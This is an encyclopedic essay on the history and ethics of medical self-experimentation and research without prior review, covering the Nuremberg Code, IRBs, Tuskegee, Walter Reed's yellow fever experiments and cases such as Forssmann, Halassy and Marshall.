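# Self-experimentation and permissionless research in frontier technology communities

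## What research review is and what it means to go without it

Self-experimentation is research in which the person who designs or runs the experiment is also its subject. Doctors did it long before any rules on human research existed, and today people outside universities do it too, with drugs, genes and home-built devices. Most medical research now goes through prior review, in which people with the power to change or stop a study examine its plan before it starts. Self-experimenters often skip this step, and in some technology communities they do so on principle.

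One of the best-known self-experiments took place in 1929. Werner Forssmann, a 25-year-old surgical intern at a small hospital in Eberswalde, near Berlin, wanted to pass a catheter, a thin flexible tube, through a vein and into a living human heart. In emergencies, doctors then delivered drugs to the heart by pushing a needle through the chest wall, and he thought a catheter would be safer. French physiologists had done something similar to a horse in 1861. According to *The Key in the Lock* (Meyers, 2016), Forssmann's superiors turned him down even when he offered to go first. In Forssmann's memoir, quoted in Siemens Healthineers MedMuseum's *A rubber tube to the heart*, the hospital's director refused him a patient, and Forssmann replied that he would prove the procedure safe on himself.

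He needed the surgical nurse to get to the sterile instruments. He spent several weeks gaining her trust, and she eventually offered herself as the subject. While his colleagues napped that afternoon, he strapped her to the operating table, numbed his own elbow when she was not looking, opened the vein and pushed the tube 30 centimetres up his arm. Then he untied her. She was furious, but she went down two flights of stairs with him to the X-ray department and held a mirror so that he could watch the screen while he advanced the tip into the right atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers. An X-ray film recorded the result.

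*Milestones in Understanding Pulmonary Circulation* points out that accounts of the experiment differ. Meyers dates it to 5 November, but Forssmann remembered a sunny day in early summer, which fits better with a paper published that same November. His profession was unimpressed, and the eminent surgeon Ferdinand Sauerbruch remarked that such capers belonged in a circus. In 1956 Forssmann shared a Nobel Prize with André Cournand and Dickinson Richards, who had made the catheter a working clinical method in the 1940s. In his Nobel lecture, *The Role of Heart Catheterization and Angiocardiography*, Forssmann (1956) complained of people who had obstructed the research with "threadbare ethical and moral objections".

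### How prior review arose

Forssmann's boss refused him permission. The committees that now make such decisions appeared a generation later and became compulsory in large part because of scandals.

In December 1946 an American military tribunal began trying 23 leading German physicians and administrators, whose alleged crimes included experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. Several of the doctors argued that their work differed little from pre-war German and American research, and that no law separated legal experiments from illegal ones. This worried two American doctors helping the prosecution. One of them, Leo Alexander, wrote a memorandum with six conditions for legitimate research. In their verdict of 19 August 1947, the judges expanded these to ten, which became the Nuremberg Code.

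The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Nuremberg Code* reproduces the Code, which begins by requiring the voluntary consent of the subject, who must know the experiment's purpose and likely hazards. Animal tests should come first, the risk must never outweigh the humanitarian importance of the problem, and the subject may stop at any time. The judges banned experiments likely to kill or disable, with a tentative exception for those in which the physicians also serve as subjects. None of the ten points requires investigators to get outside approval beforehand, and the judges made the quality of consent a "personal duty" of each investigator. The Code's legal force was doubtful, but it shaped many later ethics statements.

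Review by committee began at the US National Institutes of Health, which in 1953 started requiring a panel to approve clinical research in its own facilities. In 1966 the US Public Health Service extended the requirement to other research (Homedes and Ugalde, 2025, *¿Esperamos demasiado de los comités de ética en investigación existentes?*).

By 1966 the Public Health Service had spent 34 years on a study that such a panel would have struggled to approve. In 1932, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, it had enrolled 600 Black men, 399 of them with syphilis, to record the course of the untreated disease. The CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* reports that the researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and offered them free medical exams, meals and burial insurance. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment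 of choice for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it. The study ended only after Peter Buxtun, a whistleblower, passed documents to the Associated Press, which broke the story in July 1972. A government panel concluded that the study was "ethically unjustified" and that its results were meagre compared with the known risks.

Tuskegee was the worst of several stories that year. The philosopher Carl Elliott, who writes on medical scandals, describes others in The Hastings Center's *The Overlooked Father of Modern Research Protections*. Researchers had deliberately infected disabled children with hepatitis at the Willowbrook State School in New York, and doctors in Cincinnati had irradiated the whole bodies of cancer patients to learn how much radiation a soldier could withstand. Senator Hubert Humphrey proposed a national board of experts with power over all federally funded medical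 research, but the medical establishment fought the bill and it failed. Senator Edward Kennedy's substitute left oversight to local committees of the kind that many institutions already had. It became the National Research Act, which President Nixon signed on 12 July 1974. Elliott calls it watered down but still a clear improvement.

The responsible department had issued its own regulations on 30 May, as *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* records. Alexander Capron, a scholar of law and bioethics, thinks the department was trying to show Congress that a law was unnecessary.

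The Act also set up a temporary commission to work out the ethical principles behind research on people. The commission cut an initial list of seven principles to three in its Belmont Report, which it finished in 1978 and the government published in April 1979. Respect for persons covers consent and privacy. Beneficence means keeping risks low and benefits high. Justice means sharing the burdens of research fairly, so that poor or confined people do not bear them for everyone else. The commission did not rank the principles for cases where they conflict. They shaped the federal regulations, and in 1991 fifteen departments and agencies adopted a shared version of those regulations, known as the Common Rule.

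Drug regulation developed separately. In 1937 an American firm sold a medicine containing a poisonous solvent, which killed more than a hundred people. No law had required the firm to test it. Congress passed a stronger drug law the next year, and another in 1962 after the sedative thalidomide had injured children in the womb. Anyone who wants to try an unapproved drug on people in the United States must now first file an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the application takes effect after thirty days without the agency's explicit approval, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". Until the application takes effect, no investigator may give the drug to a human subject. FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, updated in January 2025, still lists this rule.

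A new drug then usually goes through three phases of trials. The first involves some 20 to 80 people and looks mainly for side effects and how the body handles the drug. The second tests whether the drug works, in at most a few hundred patients, and the third may enrol several thousand. Under the rules in *Investigational New Drug Application*, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the agency's reviewers concentrate on safety in phase 1. In later phases they also judge whether the study is scientifically good enough to support approval. An ethics committee must also approve a trial of this kind.

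### What a review board checks

The committee that reviews research on human subjects is called an institutional review board, or IRB, in the United States and generally a research ethics committee elsewhere. An IRB has at least five members, and the United States has about 2,300 boards. Members check that the study design minimizes risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, that subjects are chosen fairly and will give informed consent, and that vulnerable people have extra protection. Under the Common Rule, covered research may not begin until the institution has certified the board's approval.

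Review boards consider scientific value indirectly. A badly designed study exposes people to risk for nothing, so a board that weighs risk against benefit has to form some view of the science. Its members largely decide how closely to examine it. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, argues that Congress should make assessing scientific validity an explicit duty, which suggests that boards often neglect it.

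The same brief raises doubts about how well boards work. The two federal offices that oversee them rely largely on boards to report their own violations and inspect only a small percentage of boards each year. Inspections mostly check procedure, so a board could pass while approving unreasonable risks. Companies running trials pay commercial boards to review them, and these boards handled 48% of investigational drug studies in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. University boards also have a conflict of interest, since the university wants the grant. Prior review is therefore often done by people who work for the organisation running the experiment or answer to it, which means it is not external review.

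The Common Rule also forbids an IRB to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that a study produces. The lawyers Mark Rothstein and Leslie Wolf, writing in The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50*, read this to mean that boards may look only at direct effects on participants and must ignore wider consequences for society. They cite a comparison of 22 countries in which only the United States imposed this ban.

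### What US rules leave out

The United States has no general rule that research on human beings needs approval. Whether requirements apply depends on the funding, the product being studied and the institution involved. The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Many universities and hospitals voluntarily apply it to all their research on people, and a few states, notably Maryland and Virginia, extend it to all such research by law, though with little enforcement. Before the rule's latest revision, officials proposed covering research regardless of who funded it, but the final version dropped the idea.

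In most of the country, a private group can use its own money to study, for example, how a week of sleeping four hours a night affects its members' memory. It needs nobody's approval because it has no grant, no covered institution and no product to submit to a regulator.

The rules are less clear for drugs. The FDA defines a clinical investigation as any experiment that involves giving a drug to "one or more human subjects", and a sponsor may be a single individual. That wording does not exempt people who take the drug themselves. But the agency's review starts only when someone files, and an experimenter who doesn't plan to sell anything has little reason to do so. He may be breaking the rule without any reviewer having seen his plan.

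The Common Rule also applies only to research, which HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Someone who tinkers with his own body only to feel better may not be doing research in this sense, but he plausibly would be if he published the protocol for others to follow.

### Three things that are easy to confuse

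Putting oneself at risk, rejecting permission in general and experimenting on others without review can each occur separately, and an argument for one may not support another. People who defend or attack work outside the research review system often treat all three as a single practice.

Self-experimentation means that the researcher is also a subject, and it is compatible with review. A scientist can submit a protocol, get it approved and then be the first to take the dose.

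Permissionless innovation is the policy doctrine that new technology should be legal by default and that society should deal with problems as they appear. People can support it for reasons of economics or liberty without ever experimenting on anybody. Permissionless research is the related practice of doing research without first asking a regulator, ethics committee or other outside body for permission, whether from principle or from habit.

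Researchers don't need courage or a doctrine to experiment on other people without review. The Tuskegee researchers risked nothing of their own, and they worked for the government. Forssmann, at least by his own account, kept sight of the difference between risking his own heart and risking other people's. He had joined the Nazi Party in 1932, and around 1937 the personal physician of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, offered to supply him with subjects. He declined, and wrote later that he would never use "defenseless patients as guinea pigs". His self-experiment did not entitle him to experiment on others, but it may have earned him some trust. By some accounts, his director let him catheterise a dying woman after seeing the X-rays.

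### Four questions to ask of any experiment

In judging a particular case, it helps to ask who bears the risk, who agreed to it, who can check the result, and who could have stopped the work. Labels such as "self-experiment" or "unapproved" help very little.

Experiments often put third parties at risk, meaning people who neither run the experiment nor agreed to take part. A full account of the risk has to include them. A tube in one man's arm endangered hardly anyone else, but an infectious agent might endanger a great many people.

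Consent counts only if people know what they are agreeing to. The men at Tuskegee came willingly, but for a treatment that did not exist. At Willowbrook the lead researcher pointed to the parents' consent, but *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* (Mead Jasperse and Kelly, 2023) describes reasons to think the parents believed signing would move their child up a long waiting list. Forssmann's nurse is an odd case because she consented to an experiment and he deceived her to spare her from it.

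Forssmann's X-ray let any doctor see where the catheter had gone. It showed that one man had survived the procedure, but it gave no measurement of how the heart works. Within months, Otto Klein, a physician in Prague, measured the heart's output in a series of patients. Openness alone does not protect subjects. The Tuskegee researchers reported their findings in medical journals about every five years from 1936, and the study continued.

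Only someone who knows about an experiment in time and has the power to act can stop it. An FDA reviewer assessing an application meets both conditions. Forssmann's director could have stopped him but did not know about the experiment, and the nurse found out only after she got off the table, too late to stop him. The only person who tried was a fellow intern, who burst in half asleep and grabbed for the catheter, but Forssmann kicked him in the shins until he calmed down.

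## Why researchers tested on themselves first

When Forssmann offered to be his own first subject, he appealed to a custom that doctors of his day knew well. In *Personal knowledge and study participation*, the law professor Rebecca Dresser explains that scientists once saw trying an untested treatment on themselves as the most ethical way to learn how people would react to it. What they learned also helped them plan later studies on others. No committee reviewed a doctor's experiments on his patients, so his willingness to take the risk himself was often the closest thing they had to a safeguard.

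### How often they did it

Lawrence Altman, a doctor and medical correspondent of the *New York Times*, collected cases of the practice, including oral histories from twentieth-century investigators, in a book called *Who Goes First?*

Allen Weisse published a survey of self-experiments in 2012, drawing on a reference book by Arsen Fiks that lists self-experimenters and the articles reporting their results. *Self-Experimentation And Its Role In Medical Research* (o957, 2025), a set of reading notes on Weisse's paper of the same name, quotes his account of discarding 49 examples from before 1800 and sorting the remaining 465 into fifty-year periods. The practice peaked in the first half of the twentieth century. Americans accounted for a third of the cases, followed by Germans (15%), Britons (13%), Russians (11%) and the French (8%). These shares depend partly on where Fiks looked, and he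 knew the Russian literature well.

In the nineteenth century, most self-experiments concerned infectious disease and vaccines. New techniques also set off bursts of self-testing. For example, according to the medical magazine Proto (2017), many doctors tried anaesthetics on themselves in the mid-1800s and again in the 1880s, then lost interest once anaesthesia became routine.

*Self-censorship* (Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025), an article on whether journals should publish self-experiments, reports that Weisse named eight scientists who died as a direct result of their experiments. That seems low. *The relevance to medical science of doctors' self-challenge experiments with pathogens* (Brabin and Brabin, 2024), which counts only experiments in which doctors deliberately exposed themselves to infection, lists 43 from 1767 to 1873, and those alone led to six deaths, mostly from plague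 and syphilis. It lists another 140 from then until 2022, with a peak in the 1890s, when bacteriologists were identifying one germ after another. Neither count includes experiments that were never written up.

### Courage as an argument

Many early experimenters wanted to find out whether a disease was contagious, and they treated their own survival as proof. In 1816 the French doctor Nicolas Chervin drank large amounts of black vomit from a yellow fever patient and stayed well. Brabin and Brabin credit his report with leading the French Academy to end quarantine laws in 1828. Yellow fever does not spread through vomit, but it does spread through mosquitoes, which Chervin had not tested and which can travel on ships, so if he was wrong about quarantine, people in the ports would be at risk of infection.

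Doctors also used self-experiment to question each other's sincerity. Philippe Ricord, who had inoculated himself with pus from a syphilitic patient around 1849, believed that only humans could catch syphilis. He taunted his rival Joseph-Alexandre Auzias-Turenne, who had been trying to infect monkeys, to prove his convictions by inoculating himself from one of the monkeys' ulcers. When Auzias-Turenne died in 1870, scars from his attempts to inoculate himself covered his skin.

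The expectation that researchers would test on themselves first lasted well into the twentieth century. Tom Rivers, a leading virologist at the Rockefeller Foundation until 1955, said that he would ask anyone who offered him an untried vaccine, "Have you taken it?" and tell those who had not to go to hell. Colleagues also expected vaccine developers to inoculate their families and co-workers, who presumably had less choice.

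### Yellow fever in Cuba

In the most famous case, researchers did more than risk themselves. In the spring of 1900, yellow fever was epidemic in Havana, which the US Army was occupying. The Army appointed a board of four doctors to investigate: Major Walter Reed, his research assistant James Carroll, Aristides Agramonte, and Jesse Lazear of Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore.

The yellow fever board began by looking for a bacterium that the Italian scientist Giuseppe Sanarelli had blamed for the disease. Sanarelli had injected it into five patients without asking them, and three died. Pierce and Writer's *Solving the Mystery of Yellow Fever*, a collection of the board's papers, quotes the eminent physician William Osler, who called it "criminal" to deliberately inject a virulent poison into a person without their consent. Consent already mattered to leading doctors, although no law or committee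 enforced it.

The U.S. Army's yellow fever board could not find Sanarelli's bacterium in its patients and turned to a theory that the Cuban doctor Carlos Finlay had held since 1881, that mosquitoes carry the disease. The doctors needed human subjects because nobody then knew of an animal that could catch yellow fever. According to the Claude Moore Health Sciences Library's *The U.S. Army Yellow Fever Commission in Cuba*, Reed, Carroll and Lazear agreed to experiment on themselves. Agramonte, who was born in Cuba, presumed he was immune. Reed returned to Washington before the doctors began exposing themselves to mosquito bites.

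Between 11 and 25 August, Lazear let mosquitoes bite nine people, including himself, and none of them fell ill. On 27 August, Carroll let one bite him. He doubted the theory, and by Agramonte's account he was mainly trying to save a weak insect that had refused to feed that morning and might not last the night. It had bitten a severely ill patient twelve days earlier, long enough, as the board later showed, for a mosquito to become infectious. Within days Carroll was seriously ill.

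Agramonte and Lazear looked for another explanation for Carroll's illness. He had visited a yellow fever hospital and an autopsy room, so his case proved little, and they decided to test the same mosquito again. On 31 August they had it and three others bite William Dean, a 24-year-old private, though they already suspected that it might have made Carroll dangerously ill. Dean caught yellow fever and, like Carroll, recovered. In its first paper, the board called Dean "X. Y." According to the Claude Moore Health Sciences Library, this first series of tests probably went ahead without written consent, and perhaps without the full knowledge of the camp's commander.

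Lazear fell ill on 18 September and died a week later, aged 34. He left a wife, a one-year-old son and a newborn daughter. He told his colleagues that he had not experimented on himself this time, but had let a stray mosquito feed on his hand while he was holding a test tube against a hospital patient. The Claude Moore Health Sciences Library's *Jesse Lazear (1866-1900)* casts doubt on this story. Reed evidently found entries in Lazear's notebook suggesting that he had infected himself on purpose, but the notebook vanished from Reed's office after Reed died in 1902.

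Lazear's earlier bite may have contributed to his death. His colleagues recalled that he thought he was somewhat immune because the bite, in August, had not made him ill. But that mosquito had bitten a patient with a very mild case on the fifth day of illness, which is probably too late for the insect to pick up the infection.

The board had by then stopped testing on its own members. After Dean's case, Agramonte wrote, they agreed "not to tempt fate" because the work ahead did not justify risks that now seemed unnecessary. Reed, who was 49, decided on his return not to be a subject, and no infected mosquito ever bit him. The doctors had shared the risk while they half doubted that it was real, and they looked for volunteers once they were sure.

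The researchers improved the terms for volunteers. Reed got approval and money from the military governor of Cuba and the Army's Surgeon General, and in November he opened a quarantined camp named after Lazear. Volunteers included soldiers and recent Spanish immigrants. The contract signed by Antonio Benigno, one of the immigrants, is among the oldest surviving consent documents. It promised him $100 in gold, another $100 if he caught the disease, and expert care, and it warned him that he was endangering his life "to a certain extent". He would lose the money if he left early.

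Benigno also had to agree that avoiding infection on the island was "entirely impossible". The board's own figures cast doubt on that. The nearby Army post had about 1,400 residents, most of them not immune. The board counted 16 cases there between May and mid-October, and all but a few of those patients had caught the disease while visiting places such as Havana. An immigrant living in Havana ran a much higher risk than a soldier in barracks, but the wording still made the experiment seem to add almost no risk.

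After four volunteers fell ill with yellow fever within a week, several of the Spanish volunteers left. Reed wrote that those who left were showing "the soundest judgment". Mosquito bites and blood injections eventually gave 14 volunteers the disease, and all survived. Mosquito control then almost eliminated yellow fever from Cuba.

Later tributes simplified the story. *Giving Oneself* (Parsi, 2000), a short piece in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, names Lazear and Carroll as role models and quotes a plaque at Johns Hopkins that credits Lazear with "more than the courage and devotion of the soldier". Altman titled one chapter of *Who Goes First?* "The Myth of Walter Reed".

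### The moral argument

People who defend the custom usually give two reasons, which support different conclusions.

The first reason concerns consent, which means more the better a subject understands what he is agreeing to. Normally the researcher knows far more than the subject and has reasons to play down the danger, since he wants the study to happen. Review boards and consent forms exist largely to deal with these problems, which disappear when the researcher is the subject. Rosalyn Yalow, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1977 for a method of measuring tiny amounts of hormones in blood, said her laboratory always used its own members because only they could give truly informed consent.

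The second reason is fairness, the principle that nobody should impose on others a risk they would refuse themselves. The nutrition scientist Elsie Widdowson, quoted by Brabin and Brabin, said in 1958 that investigators should act as their own subjects and not do to others what they would not do to themselves. Thomas Chalmers, a pioneer of clinical trials, set a weaker standard that did not require self-experimentation. MDDUS's *DIY research*, an article from a British medical defence organisation, gives his rule that doctors should take part in a trial only if they would be willing to be randomised in it.

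If the consent argument works, it permits a researcher to experiment on his own body, but it does not extend to anyone else's, because the next subject will not share his knowledge. The fairness argument does concern other people, but it only rules experiments out. By that argument, a researcher who would refuse a treatment himself should not offer it to others. A researcher who has taken the treatment still needs another reason to think that offering it is right.

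The yellow fever board soon broke both principles. Dean, a private, had none of the doctors' knowledge. Reed had reasonably declined to take the risk himself because he thought his age made the disease more dangerous for him, but he later asked volunteers to take it. His second series was still easier to defend than the first because he had outside approval and written consent.

Experts can also misjudge their own risk. The first person to try something cannot know what will happen, however much he has read, and someone who wants to prove a theory may misjudge the danger of testing it. Lazear probably knew more about infected mosquitoes than anyone else on the board, but he still drew the wrong conclusion from his experiment on himself.

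### The exception in the Nuremberg Code

Article 5 of the Nuremberg Code bans deadly or disabling experiments "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects". On its face, this turns the custom of self-experimentation into a rule that doctors may run otherwise forbidden experiments if they share the danger.

Annas (2010), in *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code*, traces the Code's exception for self-experimentation to Walter Reed's yellow fever experiments in Cuba. The prosecutors, and apparently the judges, feared that the Nazi doctors would point out that American military researchers had also knowingly risked their subjects' lives. Leo Alexander, whose memorandum the judges had expanded into the Code, suggested a version that mentioned Reed's experiments by name. Andrew Ivy, the prosecution's other main medical adviser, proposed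 an exception for yellow fever experiments in which the scientists served as subjects alongside "non-scientific personnel".

The defence raised Reed's yellow fever experiments when cross-examining Ivy. Ivy said that he could not remember the details, but that the experiments, unlike the Nazi ones, were not done under government or military orders. The Army had, however, appointed Reed's board. Nobody at the trial argued that a researcher's willingness to be a subject could justify putting other people at risk of death.

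Annas, a professor of health law, thinks the judges should have left the exception out. He argues that in life-threatening research, the researcher's participation "adds nothing to the ethical analysis". In his view, the tribunal should have called the yellow fever studies unethical, because they would predictably kill subjects who were not investigators.

A rule can be sound even if lawyers wrote it for tactical reasons, so the exception's wording is a bigger problem than its history. "Also serve as subjects" covers mixed experiments, in which doctors and laypeople take the same risk, and Annas is surely right about those. A patient who dies in an experiment is no better off because the doctor might have died too. The exception is easier to defend when the doctors are the only subjects, since the consent argument then applies to everyone involved.

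Annas would not send a researcher who experiments only on himself to an ethics committee. He considers this "self indulgence", not research. But if two or more investigators serve as subjects together, he wants a committee to review the plan beforehand, even when the risk seems minimal, if only to confirm their estimate of it. He discusses three Danish doctors who tested whether alcohol can enter the body through the feet. He says they reasonably thought this was harmless, but their institution could still ask a committee to confirm it.

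### Enrolling other people

*Self-Experimentation*, an article in *Accountability in Research*, concludes that a researcher's own participation is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that others may take part. It is unnecessary because ethics review and informed consent are better ways to decide, and insufficient because the investigator may tolerate more risk than other people do or may be medically unusual. The article allows for exceptions in cases of unusual risk.

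Daniel Zagury, a French immunologist who developed an HIV vaccine in the 1980s, showed how badly this reasoning can go wrong. According to the Daily Herald, he felt that he could not give the vaccine to anyone before trying it himself, because it might damage the immune system or even cause AIDS. Soon after injecting himself, he gave it to a small group of children in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One adult's short-term survival is little evidence that a vaccine won't slowly damage the immune system or that it is safe for children. Three adults who later received the product died. Investigators dropped a probe against Zagury, but the US National Institutes of Health restricted collaboration with him, and the vaccine never reached the market.

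Yalow's argument about consent covered a whole laboratory, but junior members depend on its head for their jobs and references. *Self-Experimentation* warns that they may come under undue influence when investigators serve as subjects. In Havana, Agramonte's laboratory attendant, a private named Loud, bared his arm more than once to feed a weak mosquito. Loud thought it was ridiculous to consider the insects dangerous, but it is hard to tell how freely a private could have refused his officer.

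Peer pressure to self-experiment can also come from a cheerful workplace custom. In the 1940s, pharmacologists at the Danish drug company Medicinalco tested new drugs on themselves so often that people called them the "Death Battalion". Susan Hurley reports in an essay on self-experimenters that anyone who gave a blood sample got a glass of port. At the annual dinner dance, the most prolific experimenter won a plastic skeleton named Jacob. A new employee might have found it awkward to decline. The company's research director, Erik Jacobsen, felt ill after a lunchtime beer while he was taking the drug disulfiram, which led to its use against alcohol dependence.

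Owens, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Considerations for Enrolling "Invested Parties" in Large-Scale Clinical Studies*, found that US federal regulations do not specifically address investigators who experiment on themselves. Institutions still differ, with some requiring a review board's approval and others forbidding the practice. In the paper's example, a large study of long Covid, many sites had enrolled investigators and staff, while some local boards had prohibited it.

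The study only observed people, but it still ran into problems. Staff who knew how an interview was scored might give the "right" answers, and some interviews asked about illegal drug use, which few people want to discuss with a colleague. Owens and colleagues would allow staff to enrol if there are safeguards. Some could be modelled on existing policies for employees, such as barring supervisors from recruiting their own staff. The boss's own participation can't protect junior staff in this way and, if anything, makes it harder for them to say no.

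### Beata Halassy's treatment of her own cancer

Beata Halassy, a virologist at the University of Zagreb, experimented on herself to treat her own cancer, rather than to protect junior colleagues or satisfy her curiosity. In 2016 doctors diagnosed her with triple-negative breast cancer, a type that lacks the three targets of the most common drug treatments. She had a mastectomy and chemotherapy, then surgery for a small recurrence. By 2020 she had another tumour, which had grown into the chest muscle.

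She decided to treat it with viruses that infect and kill tumour cells, an approach that other researchers were already testing in clinical trials. She did not specialise in this kind of treatment, but she knew how to grow viruses. In her own laboratory she prepared a measles vaccine strain and then a vesicular stomatitis virus, which at worst gives people flu-like symptoms. She told her oncologist, who agreed to monitor her and to step in with standard treatment if the tumour progressed. The viruses were injected directly into the tumour. Within two months the tumour had shrunk considerably and come free of the muscle and skin, and surgeons removed it. She then had further conventional treatment. When the case report appeared in 2024, she had been in remission for 45 months.

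She had trouble publishing it because journals worried about the ethics of self-experimentation. The published report includes a statement that no ethics committee needed to review it because it was self-experimentation.

Pugh and colleagues use her case to separate the question of whether it is ethical to experiment on oneself from the question of whether it is ethical to publish the result as research, which the journals had conflated. On the first question, they start from John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. If the risk falls on the experimenter alone, outsiders have no right to stop her. Publication is different because it affects readers, patients and trust in science, and research is subject to limits on risk that don't apply in private life.

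They would still require review for a self-experiment that is plainly research, with a planned method and results meant to apply to other people, because they see no reason to treat it differently from other research. But many self-experiments are attempts at treatment, and these may go ahead without a committee's approval. If the experimenter can foresee wanting to publish, she should seek approval, provided that the committee can decide before she loses the benefit of the treatment. Lack of approval should not by itself block publication. Editors should ask whether she understood what she was doing, whether the risks were reasonable and whether she endangered anyone else.

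They judge whether a risk was reasonable by how large it was on the evidence available beforehand, whether the experimenter could have reduced it, whether more research could have clarified it before she lost the chance to benefit, and whether the likely gains justified it. Halassy does well on most of these criteria. Both viruses had a good safety record in people, waiting for more studies might have let the cancer spread, and she had few alternatives. However, she used research-grade preparations instead of the purer clinical grade, and the report does not explain why.

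Her experiment could have harmed others. Patients treated with live viruses can shed them and infect people nearby, though her choice of viruses and careful handling kept that risk small. Other patients might also copy her before trying standard treatment. The report warns against this, and Pugh and colleagues point out that any small study of a new treatment raises the same worry.

They also consider whether a frightened patient can consent properly and whether the hope of scientific glory might distort an expert's judgment. They are sceptical of both objections, arguing that people who are desperate or stand to gain a great deal still make real choices. A drawback of their view is that an editor judges whether a risk was reasonable only after the subject has taken it, so the check can discourage later reckless experimenters but cannot protect that subject.

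It is also easier to approve of Halassy than of someone who gets ill on purpose. *Severe experimental folate deficiency in a human subject* (2014) describes how a lone researcher deliberately developed a severe deficiency of folate, a B vitamin needed to make blood cells, and recorded how the blood changed. No ethics committee approved the study. The researcher argued that consent rules do not apply when experimenter and subject are the same person, and that the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement on medical research ethics, does not address self-experimentation. The consent argument applies here with almost no complications, because no institution was involved that could have pressured the researcher, and a psychiatrist had certified beforehand that the researcher was competent to accept the risks. But the experiment was clearly research, and no illness made it urgent,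 so by the standard of Pugh and colleagues it should have gone to a committee first.

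## What an experiment on one person can show

The man who deprived himself of folate could consent about as fully as anyone can. Whether his results hold for other people depends on the kind of claim he wanted to test, not on his consent.

One person's result can refute a claim about everyone. Forssmann's X-ray, for example, refuted the belief that a catheter in the heart must be fatal. But a single result is no use for estimating what proportion of patients a drug helps or harms, because one person can only give a rate of 0% or 100%. Most of what a doctor needs to know before treating patients is about proportions like these.

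Haematologists had long accepted that the liver stores about four months' supply of folate, a figure that came largely from an experiment the physician Victor Herbert performed on himself. *Severe experimental folate deficiency in a human subject* describes a later experiment on one man, in which a bone marrow biopsy confirmed the expected anaemia only on day 575, about nineteen months in. So four months can't be right for everybody, but results from two men can't establish what is typical. Differences between the men may also have affected the results. Herbert's diet left him short of potassium and iron, while the later subject took supplements of both and had eaten plenty of folate for years. The measurements were also unreliable. At the start of the later experiment, three commercial laboratories put the folate in the subject's red cells at roughly 1,000, 2,100 and 3,000 nanomoles per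 litre.

### Barry Marshall and the stomach bacterium

In 1984 Barry Marshall, a doctor at Fremantle Hospital in Western Australia, swallowed about a billion *Helicobacter pylori*, a spiral bacterium that lives in the stomach. At the time, most specialists blamed ulcers on stomach acid and treated them by reducing it. Marshall and the pathologist Robin Warren suspected the bacterium. *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (1984) reports that 58 of the 100 patients they had examined carried it, including almost all of those with ulcers.

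Sceptics replied that a damaged stomach might be easier for bacteria to colonise. To answer them, Marshall had to put the bacterium into a healthy stomach and see what happened. He tried rats and pigs, but the human strain did not infect them. He then drank it himself, without telling his wife or Warren until afterwards.

Marshall describes his preparations in *Professor Barry Marshall, gastroenterologist*, a 2008 interview from the Australian Academy of Science. His head of department took biopsies from his stomach, and they were clear. He grew the bacteria from a patient who had indigestion and gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but no ulcer. He had already cleared that patient's infection with antibiotics, so he knew a treatment that worked. He expected to feel nothing for a few years and then to get an ulcer.

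Instead, after five days, he began vomiting at dawn, and the liquid had no acid in it. He also felt unusually full in the evenings, but so vaguely that he wondered, "Am I imagining this?" The biopsy on day ten showed bacteria everywhere, among huge numbers of white blood cells. By day 14, according to *Attempt to fulfil Koch's postulates for pyloric Campylobacter* (1985), the gastritis had largely resolved.

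The postulates in that title are a test associated with the German bacteriologist Robert Koch. The investigator grows a germ from a sick patient, gives it to a healthy animal, waits for the same disease and then recovers the germ. Marshall had done this for gastritis, but he says he had not done it for ulcers. The title of Discover's *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* wrongly says that he gave himself one. Le Guillou (2013), in *Nobel scientists experimenting on themselves*, writes that Marshall's symptoms subsided on antibiotics and that this proved ulcers could be cured. But Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory (2005), in *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, report that the symptoms went away by themselves before his wife made him take antibiotics.

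Marshall refuted the idea that the bacterium could infect only stomachs that were already inflamed. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, cites voluntary infections like his as evidence that *H. pylori* causes gastritis, along with the worldwide association between the two and the disappearance of gastritis after treatment.

Establishing that the bacterium caused ulcers took another decade. Researchers eventually infected gerbils, and by Marshall's account half of them developed stomach ulcers within six months, a rate that an experiment on one man could not measure. Doctors also needed to know whether killing the bacterium would cure patients. An American trial found that it did, but its doctors knew who was getting the real treatment, so critics could still attribute the cures to the doctors' confidence. An Austrian trial then used fake antibiotics identical to the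 real ones, and neither doctors nor patients knew who was getting which. In 1994, a year after that trial was published, a meeting at the US National Institutes of Health endorsed antibiotics for ulcers.

If Marshall had stayed well, the bacterium could still have caused ulcers in others, since by his own account 80% of infected people have no symptoms. He was too pessimistic in thinking that two years of research would have been wasted if nothing had happened to him.

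### Max von Pettenkofer and cholera

Max von Pettenkofer, a veteran Munich hygienist, hoped for that sort of uneventful result. His rival Koch had identified a comma-shaped bacterium as the cause of cholera. According to Burnett's *Ingestion / The X Factor*, Pettenkofer thought an epidemic required the germ, a local condition such as soil moisture, and a susceptible person. On 7 October 1892, aged 73, he swallowed a pure culture of the bacterium. Oppenheimer and Susser's *Invited Commentary* (2007) describes this as an attempt to refute the claim that the germ alone was enough to cause the disease.

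Pettenkofer had a bout of diarrhoea and lived. According to the historian Mendelsohn, everyone came to accept this, including Koch, who puzzled over it. The result refuted the strong claim that the germ alone always produces severe cholera. It did not support Pettenkofer's ideas about soil, which he had not tested, and it left open whether people could get cholera without the germ.

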